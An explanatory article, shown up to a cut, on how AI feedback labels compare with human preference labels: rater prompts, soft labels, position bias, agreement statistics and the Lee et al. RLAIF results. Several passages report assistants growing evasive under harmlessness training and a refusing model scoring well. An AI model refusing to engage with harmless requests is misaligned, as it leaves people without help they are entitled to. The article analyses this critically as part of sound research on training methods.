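# Where AI feedback matches human preference labels and where it fails, with particular attention to culture and unfamiliar harms

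## What preference labels are and how people and AI models produce them

A preference label records that one response to a prompt is better, or safer, than another. Developers of large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, use these labels late in training. By then the model can write fluently because it has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Learning to predict text does not determine which of several fluent answers a person would want, so developers use preference labels to provide that information. People made the labels at first, but since 2022 developers have also used language models to make them, a practice known as AI feedback.

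Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) both train a model on labels that mark which response is better. They differ only in the rater, which is a person in RLHF and an AI model in RLAIF. Both kinds of rater work from a written policy (the instructions, rubric or list of principles that define "better" for the task).

### One pair of answers, from prompt to trained model

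Suppose a user asks what to bring to dinner at a new colleague's home. The model being trained generates two answers. Answer A recommends a good bottle of wine. Answer B recommends sweets or fruit, and advises checking whether the colleague drinks before buying wine.

A human rater reads the instructions, a prompt and two answers, then picks one answer. That choice is the preference label, and it depends on the instructions as well as the rater. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. Anthropic had earlier asked paid crowdworkers simply to choose the more harmless response, which probably produced many labels favouring evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". For later tests, it told workers that if two responses were equally harmless, they should prefer the one that engaged with the question and explained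 its objection, so the same pair could get the opposite label.

An AI rater receives the same material and returns numbers, for instance 0.6 for B and 0.4 for A.

Both raters' labels affect the assistant indirectly, through a reward model. Developers train this model on many thousands of labels to take a prompt and a single response and output a score, r. For the human choice of B over A, training reduces −log σ(r(B) − r(A)), where σ converts the difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. This quantity shrinks as B's score rises above A's. Over the whole dataset, the reward model learns whatever features distinguish chosen responses from rejected ones.

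The last step is reinforcement learning, in which the assistant writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more probable. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score for drifting far from the starting model, because training on the score alone can produce unnatural text that the reward model rates highly. If all goes well, the assistant then tends to mention the colleague's habits when someone asks about a dinner gift. In both RLHF and RLAIF, the reward model scores these new answers without any rater seeing them. It can only extend the judgements in its labels.

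### How an AI rater makes a label

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), a Google study that compared human and AI labels, describes the procedure in detail. Its AI raters were three sizes of PaLM 2, a family of Google language models, none specially trained for rating.

The AI rater's prompt opens with instructions. Short instructions contain little more than a request to choose the better response, while detailed ones resemble the guidelines that companies give to human raters. Worked examples may follow, each with a pair of responses and the correct label. The pair to judge comes next, and the prompt ends with words such as "Preferred Response=", so that the likely next token is "1" or "2".

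A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Lee and colleagues took the probabilities of "1" and "2" and rescaled them to sum to one. If the model gives 0.44 to "1", 0.36 to "2" and the remaining 0.20 to other tokens, the rescaled probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45. This pair is called a soft label, as opposed to a hard label, which would record only that "1" was more probable.

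Soft and hard labels affect the reward model's training differently. With a soft label of 0.6 for B, the fit is best when σ(r(B) − r(A)) equals 0.6, which puts the two scores about 0.41 apart. With a hard label, the fit keeps improving as the gap widens, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. When Bai and colleagues tried both kinds, soft labels gave much better results.

A soft label of 0.6 for B is one model's probability for one token, not the share of people who would choose B. Bai and colleagues found these probabilities fairly well calibrated, with options given about 0.6 being right about 60 per cent of the time, but they tested this on questions whose right answers they had set themselves. Where two groups would choose differently, there is no single right answer to calibrate against.

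Developers can also ask the rater to reason in writing before it answers. Lee and colleagues had the rater write an explanation of which response was better, then added the explanation to the prompt and read off the probabilities of "1" and "2" as before. With the short instructions, this raised agreement with human labels by a little over one percentage point on each of their three tasks (summaries, helpfulness and harmlessness). Adding two worked examples raised agreement on harmlessness from 69.4 to 72.1 per cent, but adding eight to the detailed instructions lowered agreement on summaries from 77.4 to 69.8 per cent. An accuracy figure for an AI rater therefore applies to a particular combination of model and prompt.

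Written reasoning makes soft labels more extreme. The explanation usually ends by naming a winner, so the model then gives that answer a probability of nearly 1, however close the pair was. Bai and colleagues therefore limited every such label to between 0.4 and 0.6. Without the limit, the assistants they trained gave more extreme responses.

### Position bias

AI raters often favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. Lee and colleagues showed AI models each pair of summaries twice, reversing the order the second time, and counted how often a model picked the same position both times. The largest PaLM 2 model did so for 18 per cent of pairs, the middle one for 21 per cent and the smallest for 56 per cent. In these cases, the largest model nearly always chose the first summary shown, while the two smaller models nearly always chose the second.

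The usual remedy is to ask the rater twice, swapping the order of the answers, and average the scores. For the dinner answers, the rater gives A 0.55 and B 0.45 when A is shown first, but A 0.25 and B 0.75 when B is shown first. The answer shown first scored higher both times, so either result alone would be suspect. The averages, 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, form the soft label that goes to the reward model.

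Averaging the rater's judgments over both orders doubles the number of judgments needed and only partly corrects position bias. Suppose the bias towards one position is strong enough to turn an even pair into 90 to 10 in either order. If the rater would favour an answer 73 to 27 without this bias, the average comes out at about 60 to 40 (assuming the bias acts on the logarithm of the odds). The rater's preferred answer still comes out ahead, but much less strongly. Averaging also doesn't remove biases that stay with the answer when the order changes, such as a preference for long responses or for text by the rater's own model family.

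Newer models still show position bias. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) showed three models 1,120 pairs of answers in both orders. The two verdicts were inconsistent for 25.3 per cent of pairs with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4 per cent with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model and 76.2 per cent with Llama 3 8B. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which compared raters on summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second position in both orders 794 times and the first position in both orders once. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash the counts were 68 and 38, a much weaker bias. All of these are small or economical models, so the results are limited evidence about the largest current ones. However, the bias differs too much between these models for a single correction factor to work, so it has to be measured for each rater.

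*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), drawing on earlier experiments, reports that position bias is strongest when the two responses are closest in quality. This is a problem for comparisons of tone or cultural fit, where both answers may be correct and competent but differ only slightly. Some researchers now go beyond averaging. *DIAL* (2026) treats display order as a variable in a statistical model of the comparisons, estimates its effect for each rater, and then uses a limited number of human comparisons to bring the corrected verdicts closer to human preferences.

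### Pairwise labels and single ratings

A rater can also judge one response by itself, either on a scale or as safe or unsafe. Lee and colleagues used single-response ratings in a variant of RLAIF that has no reward model. The AI rater scores each response from 1 to 10, and the researchers average the ten possible scores, weighting each by the probability the rater assigns it. For example, a rater split evenly between 7 and 8 gives 7.5. The researchers then rescale this average to between −1 and 1 and use it as the reward.

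For harmlessness, rating each response separately often works better than ranking responses against each other. When Lee and colleagues had people evaluate their finished models, the evaluators ranked summaries and helpful answers but labeled each response in the safety task as harmless or harmful. Many of those responses were equally safe, so a forced ranking would have recorded differences that did not exist.

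Comparative and absolute judgements of the same model can move in opposite directions. Bai and colleagues followed an assistant trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Late in its training, crowdworkers who compared its responses with those of other models rated it lower and lower on harmlessness. Yet its responses became less harmful on an absolute scale from 0 to 4, as scored by a model trained to predict workers' ratings. The researchers suspected that growing evasiveness explained the difference, since a refusal to engage does no harm but loses to an equally harmless response that also explains itself.

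Much of the evidence on culture and unfamiliar harms comes from ratings of single responses, while the training process above uses pairs. Two single ratings by the same rater imply a preference whenever they differ. For example, a rater that calls response A unsafe and response B safe has in effect ranked B above A on safety. But a pairwise label doesn't show whether either response is safe, because both may be safe or both dangerous.

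Whether an error in rating single responses carries over to comparing pairs depends on the type of error. A rater that is too strict with everything will score badly on safe-or-unsafe verdicts, but it may still rank every pair correctly because it is equally strict with both responses. A blind spot can affect both tasks. If an AI rater sees nothing wrong with recommending wine to a host who does not drink, it will pass an answer that does so, and that judgement gives it no reason to prefer an answer without the recommendation. It may still choose the better answer because that answer is longer or more careful, or because the contrast reveals the problem. Failure on single ratings is therefore good reason to expect trouble with pairs that differ in the same respect, but it does not give the error rate on those pairs.

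Order effects also occur in single ratings. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) varied the order in which a rubric listed its possible scores and found a systematic bias towards scores in certain positions. The order of the criteria affected the ratings too.

### Constitutional AI and current practice

RLAIF at first replaced only some human labels. In the 2022 Constitutional AI paper, Bai and colleagues kept 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and replaced the human comparisons for harmlessness with 182,831 made by a language model. They trained one reward model on both sets, with AI labels making up about 57 per cent of the data. The AI rater was given a conversation, two responses and one principle drawn at random from a list of 16, the "constitution" of the title. One principle was to choose the response that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely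 give.

People still wrote the principles, the worked examples and 42,496 of the prompts designed to provoke harmful responses. But they no longer decided, case by case, what counted as harmful or polite; the model interpreted those words using what it had learned in training. Bai and colleagues called their choice of principles fairly ad hoc, and wrote that a larger set of stakeholders should redevelop the principles and adapt them to the place where a model is used.

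Anthropic still uses both sources of labels. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a technical report published in February 2026, lists RLHF and reinforcement learning from AI feedback among the training methods and mentions crowdworkers who do "preference selection". A month earlier, when Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, it said that Claude uses the document to produce training data, including "rankings of possible responses". The constitution used to be a list of standalone principles and is now a long text that explains its reasons, but the method is recognisably the one from 2022.

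The share of labels that come from AI is much harder to establish. The closest thing to a figure is for Claude 4, a 2025 model. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, the "vast majority" of alignment training at that time was standard chat-based RLHF data. Anthropic has published less about later models. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference data used during reinforcement learning" and, separately, synthetic data from language models, but doesn't split the preference data into human and AI labels. The entries for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 in Anthropic's October model report (2026) mention only "substantial post-training" towards the values in the constitution. The same report gives more detail on AI ratings in evaluation. For example, a Claude model grades the answers to 1,350 pairs of requests on political topics to check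 that opposing sides get equal treatment.

AI developers deliberately withhold some information about their training data. For its *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models asked Anthropic for the main sources of its synthetic data and the purpose of each. Anthropic declined to answer because it considered the information proprietary, and it withheld most details of its human-made data for the same reason. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the annual comparison that includes this report, found that training data is among the subjects on which companies disclose least. Outsiders can test how well AI raters perform, but without this information they cannot tell how much of a commercial model's behaviour depends on AI labels.

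## How agreement between AI and human labels is measured

Researchers usually test an AI rater by having it label items that people have already labelled. The agreement rate is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. Whether an agreement rate of 90 per cent is good depends on how often the raters would match by chance and how often people match one another.

### Agreement beyond chance

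Suppose human raters mark 95 of 100 chatbot responses as safe and 5 as unsafe. An AI rater that answers "safe" every time has a 95 per cent agreement rate with them, even though it misses every unsafe response.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that the label frequencies alone would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement rate, and p_e is the rate expected if each rater assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the example, people label 95 per cent of the items "safe" and the AI labels all of them "safe", so by chance they would agree on "safe" for 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 of the items and on "unsafe" for 0.05 × 0 = 0. This makes p_e 0.95, the same as p_o, so kappa is zero.

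Another AI rater might correctly flag four of the five unsafe responses but also flag four safe ones. It makes five errors too, so its agreement rate is again 95 per cent. But it labels eight responses unsafe, which gives a p_e of 0.95 × 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.08 = 0.878 and a kappa of 0.59. Kappa therefore separates a useful rater from a useless one with the same agreement rate. But kappa is unstable when one label is rare. If this rater missed one more unsafe response, its agreement rate would fall by only one percentage point, but its kappa would drop from 0.59 to 0.47.

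Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to disagreement. It divides the observed disagreement by the disagreement expected from the overall label distribution, then subtracts the result from 1. Alpha can handle more than two raters, missing labels and ordered scales, so it suits studies with large rater pools. For two raters and many items, it is usually close to kappa. The rater that labels every item "safe" gets an alpha of −0.02.

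The same problem shows up in real data. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated text-labelling tasks from 14 political science papers. On a task about commercial issues, where few texts deserved a "yes", pairs of human raters agreed 90 per cent of the time, but alpha was only 0.37. On a task about fiscal policy, they agreed 88 per cent of the time, but alpha was 0.73.

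Skewed labels mostly affect safe-or-unsafe ratings of single responses. In pairwise comparisons with a random display order, each position should win about half the time. Chance agreement is therefore about 0.5, and kappa is roughly 2p_o − 1, where p_o is the observed agreement. The 77.4 per cent agreement that Lee and colleagues measured on summaries would correspond to a kappa of about 0.55.

### The human ceiling

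Whether 0.55 is good depends on how much human raters agree with one another on the same items, which is called the human ceiling. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) trained language models to write more varied stories. They used an AI rater to label each story's genre, style and tone, and rewarded the models for spreading their stories across the categories. On the part of the data they checked, the AI rater agreed with people 89.9 per cent of the time, while people agreed with one another 91.6 per cent of the time. By this measure, the AI rater was close to the human ceiling. The two percentages don't show whether the AI rater and the people had trouble with the same stories.

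An AI rater can exceed the human ceiling. One reason is that researchers often compare the AI rater with the majority vote of several people, but compare people with each other one at a time. A majority vote is easier to match because it removes much of the variation between individuals.

Suppose each item in a yes-or-no task has a usual reading, and each person independently gives that reading 80 per cent of the time. Two people agree when both give it or both miss it, which happens on 0.64 + 0.04 = 68 per cent of items. The majority of three people gives the usual reading on about 90 per cent of items. An AI rater exactly as reliable as one person would match that majority on about 74 per cent of items, so it would seem to exceed the human ceiling of 68 per cent by six points.

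An AI rater can also exceed the ceiling by being more consistent than individual people. If it always gave the usual reading, it would match each person on 80 per cent of items, while two people match each other on 68 per cent. Researchers have to compare the AI rater with individuals as well as with the majority to tell these cases apart.

When Nakamura and colleagues replaced individual human labels with the majority vote of three people, the AI raters' alpha rose by 0.08 on average, even though the AI labels hadn't changed. Using the AI raters' majority vote instead of their individual labels raised agreement with individual people by 0.07. The researchers point out that higher agreement with a majority doesn't make a label more accurate, because the majority can overrule a minority reading that is just as defensible.

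The ceiling also depends on the written instructions. On one of the 14 tasks, about the domestic politics of a foreign adversary, alpha among the human raters was about 0.27. After the researchers rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, the same people labelled the same texts again, and alpha rose to 0.64. Several recent AI raters also agreed more with the human raters, reaching 0.54 to 0.64, but two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the longer instructions. A low ceiling can therefore reflect unclear instructions, in which case matching it is not much of an achievement.

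### AI raters and crowd workers on 14 tasks

The 14 tasks were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a text is about taxes or uses moral rhetoric. The three authors, all doctoral students in political science or public policy, labelled 100 texts for each paper without discussing them. Thirteen language models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, labelled the same texts using the same instructions.

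On the seven tasks where the human raters agreed most, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except Mistral 7B had an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. On the other seven tasks, the human average was only 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. On these harder tasks, the models therefore agreed with the raters more than the raters agreed with each other. The majority-vote effect cannot explain this result because the models were compared with individual people.

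The researchers also recruited 165 crowd workers in the United States and gave each 20 texts from one of the papers. Half were the texts on which the models agreed most, and half were those on which they agreed least. On these texts, mean alpha with the three human coders was 0.329 for the AI raters and 0.199 for the crowd workers, a difference of 0.129 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.033 to 0.226).

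The AI raters agreed with the human coders more than the crowd workers did on 11 of the 14 papers. The crowd workers did better on two of the other three, scoring 0.432 against 0.215 on whether a text portrayed Western dysfunction and 0.344 against 0.273 on finance. They also scored higher on the third, on gun control, but that difference means little because both groups scored about −0.15, which is worse than chance.

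These results use the authors' own labels as the standard. The authors did not train or practice for the tasks, and they acknowledge that a trained team would probably have agreed more, which would have raised the ceiling. On three of the tasks, they disagreed with the original papers' human labels no more than they disagreed among themselves.

These annotation tasks also don't involve preference labels. An annotator can decide whether a text mentions taxes by applying a definition, but choosing the better of two answers requires weighing several qualities against each other. The study is therefore better evidence about safe-or-unsafe ratings under a clear written policy than about preferences between responses.

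Much of the disagreement, among both people and models, was over the same texts. The researchers set aside one human rater at a time and checked whether the other two agreed. On the seven higher-agreement tasks, models matched the held-out rater on about 89 per cent of texts where the other two agreed and 66 per cent where those two disagreed. Five political scientists also labelled texts from two of the papers. They agreed with one another 93 per cent of the time on texts where the models agreed, but only 60 per cent where the models disagreed.

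Nakamura and colleagues conclude that a mismatch between an AI label and a human label shouldn't automatically count as an AI error, since the text or the instructions may allow both. This is persuasive for texts that divide people but less reassuring for texts on which everyone agrees, because raters with similar backgrounds can all overlook the same thing. If three people and 13 models all miss an insult that a local reader would notice, the text will seem clear and the agreement rate will be high, even though the label is wrong.

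### What a single agreement figure hides

An agreement figure measures how closely an AI rater matches a particular pool of raters. Suppose ten people, eight from one country and two from another, judge 100 responses. People from the same country always agree with each other, but the two groups disagree on ten responses. An AI rater that always sides with the larger group matches the majority vote on all 100 responses, and its average agreement with individuals is 98 per cent, yet it disagrees with the smaller group on all ten disputed responses. This matters in practice because rater pools in different countries, such as the United States and China, can apply different standards.

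The agreement rate also depends on which items the researchers kept. Researchers often drop items that raters found unclear to get clean reference labels. This makes sense for checking whether an AI rater can handle obvious cases, but it also raises the agreement rate. In the political science study, at least one of the three human raters dissented on 395 of the 1,400 texts, or 28 per cent. Keeping only the texts on which all three agreed would have removed many of the cases on which the models did worst. In a safety dataset, the removed items could include those that offend people from one culture but seem harmless to everyone else.

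Finally, an agreement rate doesn't show where the errors are. Suppose an AI rater judges 1,000 responses, 50 from each of 20 harm categories, and gets 50 wrong. The errors might be spread across the categories, with two or three in each, or the rater might have misjudged all 50 responses about unqualified financial advice. Its agreement rate is 95 per cent either way. Kappa can be identical too, because it depends only on how many items fall into each combination of AI and human labels. But concentrated errors can do more damage in training, since a reward model can learn them as a consistent rule.

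Averages over several tasks have the same weakness. In the political science study, AI raters had a mean alpha of 0.329, but alpha ranged from 0.658 on taxes to −0.159 on gun control. A useful report of an AI rater's performance therefore includes agreement for each group of raters and each category, along with how many items the researchers excluded and why.

### The alternative annotator test

None of these measures comes with a threshold for deciding that an AI rater is good enough to replace people. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a statistical test for that decision. It requires at least three human raters and usually 50 to 100 items that they have all labelled. It works as follows:

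1. Leave out one human rater, say Ana. For each item, score the AI rater's label by the share of the remaining people who gave the same label, and score Ana's label in the same way.
2. Count the share of items on which the AI rater scored at least as high as Ana, and the share on which Ana scored at least as high as the AI rater. Ties count for both.
3. Use a paired t-test to check whether the AI rater's share is significantly greater than Ana's share minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects the lower cost of AI labels.
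4. Repeat these steps for every human rater, correcting for the number of tests. The AI rater passes if it wins against at least half of them.

This procedure avoids the unfair comparison with a majority vote because it compares both the AI rater's labels and those of the person it might replace with the labels of the same remaining people.

The choice of ε can decide the result. Suppose the AI rater scores higher than Ana on 14 of 100 items, Ana scores higher on 18, and they tie on 68. The two shares are then 82 and 86 per cent. The AI rater doesn't win against Ana with an ε of 0.1, which Calderon and colleagues recommend when the human raters are crowd workers, but it does with 0.2, which they recommend for experts. They reason that experts cost more and are more reliable, so a slightly worse substitute is easier to justify. But the higher ε also gives an AI rater more leeway on tasks where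 mistakes may be harder to spot. When the researchers varied ε for four models, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset with values above 0.3, and nearly every model failed with values below 0.05.

The main experiment covered six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and ten datasets. With the best prompting method, at least one model passed on every dataset except MT-Bench, the one closest to preference labelling, in which experts chose the better of two conversations or declared a tie. GPT-4o matched the experts' majority label on 68 per cent of comparisons, slightly above the 66 per cent on which the experts matched one another, but it still didn't win against any of the three experts. The dataset had only 120 comparisons with about two expert labels each, which provided little evidence for the test. A model can fail without being a worse rater than people, because failure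 means only that the data didn't justify replacing them.

A model that passes overall can also have specific weaknesses. In a dataset of replies to queer teenagers seeking support, experts rated each reply on ten qualities. GPT-4o passed overall, winning against three of the four experts. When the researchers tested each quality separately, all six models passed on sensitivity but failed on four others. Those failures often involved emotional intelligence or understanding context.

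This test can also fail when labels are skewed. In a dataset of news summaries, experts gave the top score for factual consistency 89 per cent of the time, so an AI rater that always gave the top score would pass because of the many ties. The researchers address this by giving more weight to items with rarer labels. They also warn against choosing careless human raters to make an AI rater look good, and ask others to report how well their human raters agreed with one another.

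Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks with distinct categories, the best possible AI rater under their test always predicts the majority vote. This is reasonable for factual tasks but a limitation for offensive language, where, as they note, the person who spots the problem is often a single rater from an underrepresented group. They suggest giving such raters or their labels more weight, which requires researchers to decide in advance which raters' disagreement should count more.

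### Testing when raters label different items

The test requires the same people to label every item, but preference datasets often don't meet this requirement because many raters each contribute only a few judgements. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) developed a version without this requirement. For each item, they draw three human labels at random and calculate alpha for the whole set. Then they replace one of the three labels with the AI rater's and calculate alpha again. They repeat this many times with different samples of items. The AI rater passes if they can be confident that the replacement doesn't increase disagreement by more than 10 per cent.

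For example, human alpha was 0.28 on MultiPref, a dataset of preferences between responses. That leaves disagreement of 0.72, so the AI rater may lower alpha by at most 0.072. Replacing one human label with one from Gemini 3.1 Pro raised alpha to 0.33, while using GPT-5.6 Terra lowered it to 0.24. On DICES-350, a dataset of chatbot conversations rated for safety, human alpha was only 0.20, and 10 of the 11 models lowered it. Gemini 3.7 Flash lowered it to 0.06, far outside the permitted margin, even though it is one of the stronger models in the study.

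Across 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, AI raters passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 95 with each model's best prompting method. One image dataset also had independent correct labels, so the researchers could check the test itself. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

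Most preference datasets have no such independent answers, so the test can show only whether an AI rater fits the existing rater pool. It cannot detect a bias that the people and the AI rater share. A pass also means little when people hardly agree with each other. In simulations, AI raters that labelled at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. The safety dataset just reaches that level.

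The researchers also simulated a pool with a larger and a smaller group that held different views. An AI rater that followed the larger group usually passed, while one that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated the pool. To address this, they propose running the test separately within each group. This requires at least three labels per response from every group, so checking an AI rater against ten cultural groups would take at least 30 human labels per response.

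## Tasks on which AI labels match human labels

Lee and colleagues compared AI labels with human labels, and also compared the models trained on each. Their study, released in 2023 and published in 2024, used PaLM 2 raters that are now several generations old. Later studies use better raters, but the ones discussed below compare only labels, so the older study is still useful for checking whether similar labels produce similar models.

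### Label agreement on three tasks

The human labels came from two existing collections. In one, workers hired by OpenAI compared pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. In the other, Anthropic's crowdworkers talked to an assistant and, at each turn, picked the more helpful of two replies or, when trying to provoke bad behaviour, the more harmful one. Lee and colleagues sampled 3,000 to 4,000 pairs for each task. They counted a match when the AI rater gave the higher probability to the response the person had chosen.

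With the best prompts, AI labels agreed with human labels 78.0 per cent of the time on summaries, 72.1 per cent on harmlessness and 69.1 per cent on helpfulness, which correspond to kappas of about 0.56, 0.44 and 0.38.

The best prompt differed across the three tasks. Detailed instructions with written reasoning worked best for summaries, and short instructions with written reasoning worked best for helpfulness. For harmlessness, the best prompt had short instructions, two worked examples and no reasoning. Reasoning helped less when the instructions were detailed, adding 0.6 percentage points on summaries, 0.2 on helpfulness and nothing on harmlessness.

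Worked examples helped only on harmlessness. On summaries, Lee and colleagues tried ten different examples one at a time, and none improved on the prompt without an example. They suggest that the model already understood the task well enough for examples to be a distraction. Examples may be more useful when they concern the case being judged. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a study of how AI agents handle private information, AI raters came closer to the researchers' own labels when the prompt showed how people had labelled responses to the same request. The fullest prompt, though, included human labels for the response being judged, which made the task much easier.

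Asking for more reasoning didn't help either. Lee and colleagues had the rater write 16 explanations for each pair of summaries, with some randomness in the wording, and averaged the resulting labels. Agreement fell from 78.0 to 76.2 per cent with the least randomness and to 72.8 per cent with the most.

The size of the rater model affected agreement with human labels more than most changes to the prompt did. On summaries, agreement was 78.0 per cent for the largest PaLM 2 model, 73.8 per cent for the middle one and 62.7 per cent for the smallest.

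### Models trained on AI and human labels

For each task, Lee and colleagues trained one model with RLHF and another with RLAIF. Both started from the smallest PaLM 2 model, while the AI labels came from the largest. The baseline was the same small model before training on these preference labels. People then judged about 2,000 sets of responses, with three people judging each set.

| Task | Best label agreement | Reward model's accuracy on new human labels | People's judgement of the trained models |
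|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 78.0% | 79.3% (human labels), 74.2% (AI labels) | Chose RLAIF over RLHF 50% of the time |
| Helpfulness | 69.1% | 76.0% (human labels), 67.8% (AI labels) | Chose RLAIF over RLHF 52% of the time |
| Harmlessness | 72.1% | 72.1% (human labels), 69.7% (AI labels) | Harmless responses: RLAIF 88%, RLHF 76%, baseline 64% |

Evaluators showed no significant preference between RLAIF and RLHF on either summaries or helpfulness. They also preferred both to the baseline at similar rates, with 71 per cent for RLAIF and 73 per cent for RLHF on summaries, and 63 and 64 per cent on helpfulness.

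Length explains part of the improvement over the baseline. The RLAIF and RLHF summaries averaged 164 and 161 characters, while the baseline's averaged 132, and people often favour longer responses. When Lee and colleagues estimated the results for summaries of equal length, RLAIF's win rate over the baseline fell to 59 per cent and RLHF's to 61 per cent. RLAIF's win rate against RLHF changed little when length was controlled for, at 47 per cent on summaries and 50 per cent on helpfulness.

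The two models may have written differently despite the even split. In the summaries, Lee and colleagues noticed that the RLHF model sometimes invented plausible details, such as the age of a post's author, where the RLAIF model did not. The RLAIF model sometimes wrote run-on sentences or ended with a question that wasn't in the original post. To check these impressions, they had people rank 70 pairs of summaries for accuracy, coverage and coherence without knowing which model wrote which. The scores did not differ significantly, but 70 pairs are only enough to detect a fairly large difference.

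### Whether better agreement trains a better model

Lee and colleagues trained two summarisation models on AI labels from different prompts. Labels from the first prompt agreed with human labels 76.1 per cent of the time, and labels from the second agreed 78.0 per cent of the time. Evaluators preferred the model trained on the second set 59 per cent of the time, or about 55 per cent after correcting for length.

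That is a surprisingly large effect for a difference of less than two percentage points, and agreement may not be the only cause. The better prompt also asked for written reasoning, which tends to make soft labels more extreme. But the reward model trained on the labels with lower agreement matched new human labels more often, 77.9 per cent of the time compared with 74.2 per cent for the other. Lee and colleagues conclude that a reward model's accuracy does not reliably predict how well it will work in training, though they caution that they tested only two models.

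A second experiment suggests that agreement matters much less. Labels from the smallest PaLM 2 model agreed with human labels only 62.7 per cent of the time, yet evaluators preferred the model trained on them to the baseline 68 per cent of the time. When the labels came from the largest PaLM 2 model, evaluators preferred the trained model 71 per cent of the time, and the difference was not statistically significant. A 15-point drop in agreement therefore lowered the final result by about three points, perhaps because scattered label errors can partly cancel out in training.

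Some of the remaining loss came from the reward model. In the variant without one, the small rater scored each new summary directly during training. Evaluators preferred the resulting model to the baseline 74 per cent of the time, and to the model trained with a reward model 60 per cent of the time. The variant also worked for helpfulness, where it beat the baseline 66 per cent of the time, even though the rater and the model in training started as the same model.

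Combining human and AI labels did not help. A summarization model trained on both beat the baseline 71 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for a model trained on human labels alone, and people preferred its summaries to the human-only model's 48 per cent of the time. Neither difference was significant. Lee and colleagues suggest training on AI labels first and human labels afterwards, or collecting far more AI labels than human ones. The second option would be affordable, since they estimated that a label cost 6 cents from GPT-4 and 67 cents from a person, at 2023 prices.

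### How well the claim of parity holds up

Lee and colleagues wrote that 78 per cent agreement between AI and human labels on summaries was good in absolute terms because human raters agree with each other 73 to 77 per cent of the time. But they measured the 78 per cent only on pairs of summaries to which OpenAI's workers had given one of the two most confident ratings at either end of a nine-point scale. The figures for human raters come from pairs without this filter.

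The original study, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), found that agreement between workers and OpenAI's researchers across the whole project ranged from about 65 per cent on the hardest pairs to about 85 per cent on the easiest. On one set of comparisons, the workers agreed with the researchers 77 per cent of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73 per cent of the time. For the high-confidence set, the researchers chose a confidence cut-off for each worker so that labels above it would match the researchers' labels about 80 per cent of the time.

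That 80 per cent is a fairer benchmark for the filtered pairs, but it is still rough because Lee and colleagues applied the same cut-off to every worker. The AI rater came close to this level of human agreement but did not exceed it. People can also agree much more often than they usually do. OpenAI's researchers agreed on about 95 per cent of the comparisons they had discussed with each other.

For the other two tasks, the closest measure of human agreement comes from the study that produced the labels, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63 per cent of the time on a mixed sample of some 320 pairs. The AI rater matched the crowdworkers' labels more often, 69 and 72 per cent of the time on the two tasks. However, two crowdworkers might have agreed with each other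 more often than the researchers agreed with them.

Agreement of around 70 per cent is not unusual for people on such tasks. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), which used different data, crowdworkers agreed with one another 69.0 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 66.5 per cent on safety. When they had to combine both qualities into one preference, agreement fell to 61.7 per cent. Some disagreement comes from how researchers ask the question. Early in work on *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset of safety labels, workers disagreed about whether a factually wrong answer counted as harmful and how an assistant should discuss topics such as gun control. Agreement rose by about 15 per cent once the researchers split the rating into separate stages.

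On harmlessness, the AI rater disagreed with more than a quarter of the human labels. Yet people judged the model trained on the AI labels harmless 88 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for the model trained on the human labels. The gap was statistically significant, and correcting for length widened it slightly (91 against 78 per cent).

So an AI rater doesn't have to reproduce individual crowdworkers' choices to train a model that people consider safe. Anthropic had largely let its workers define "harmful" for themselves, and Lee and colleagues' evaluators answered a different question, whether each response was harmful. The AI rater may have applied a standard closer to the evaluators', or just a more consistent one.

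The result doesn't show that the AI rater was right whenever it disagreed with a person. A model that refused more often could have scored well without being more useful. The test conversations also came from the same collection as the training data. Many attempts to provoke an assistant involve obvious harms such as violence or fraud, and the worked examples in the AI rater's prompt were about embezzlement and ransomware. The 88 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence about subtler harms.

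### GPT-4 and the MT-Bench comparison

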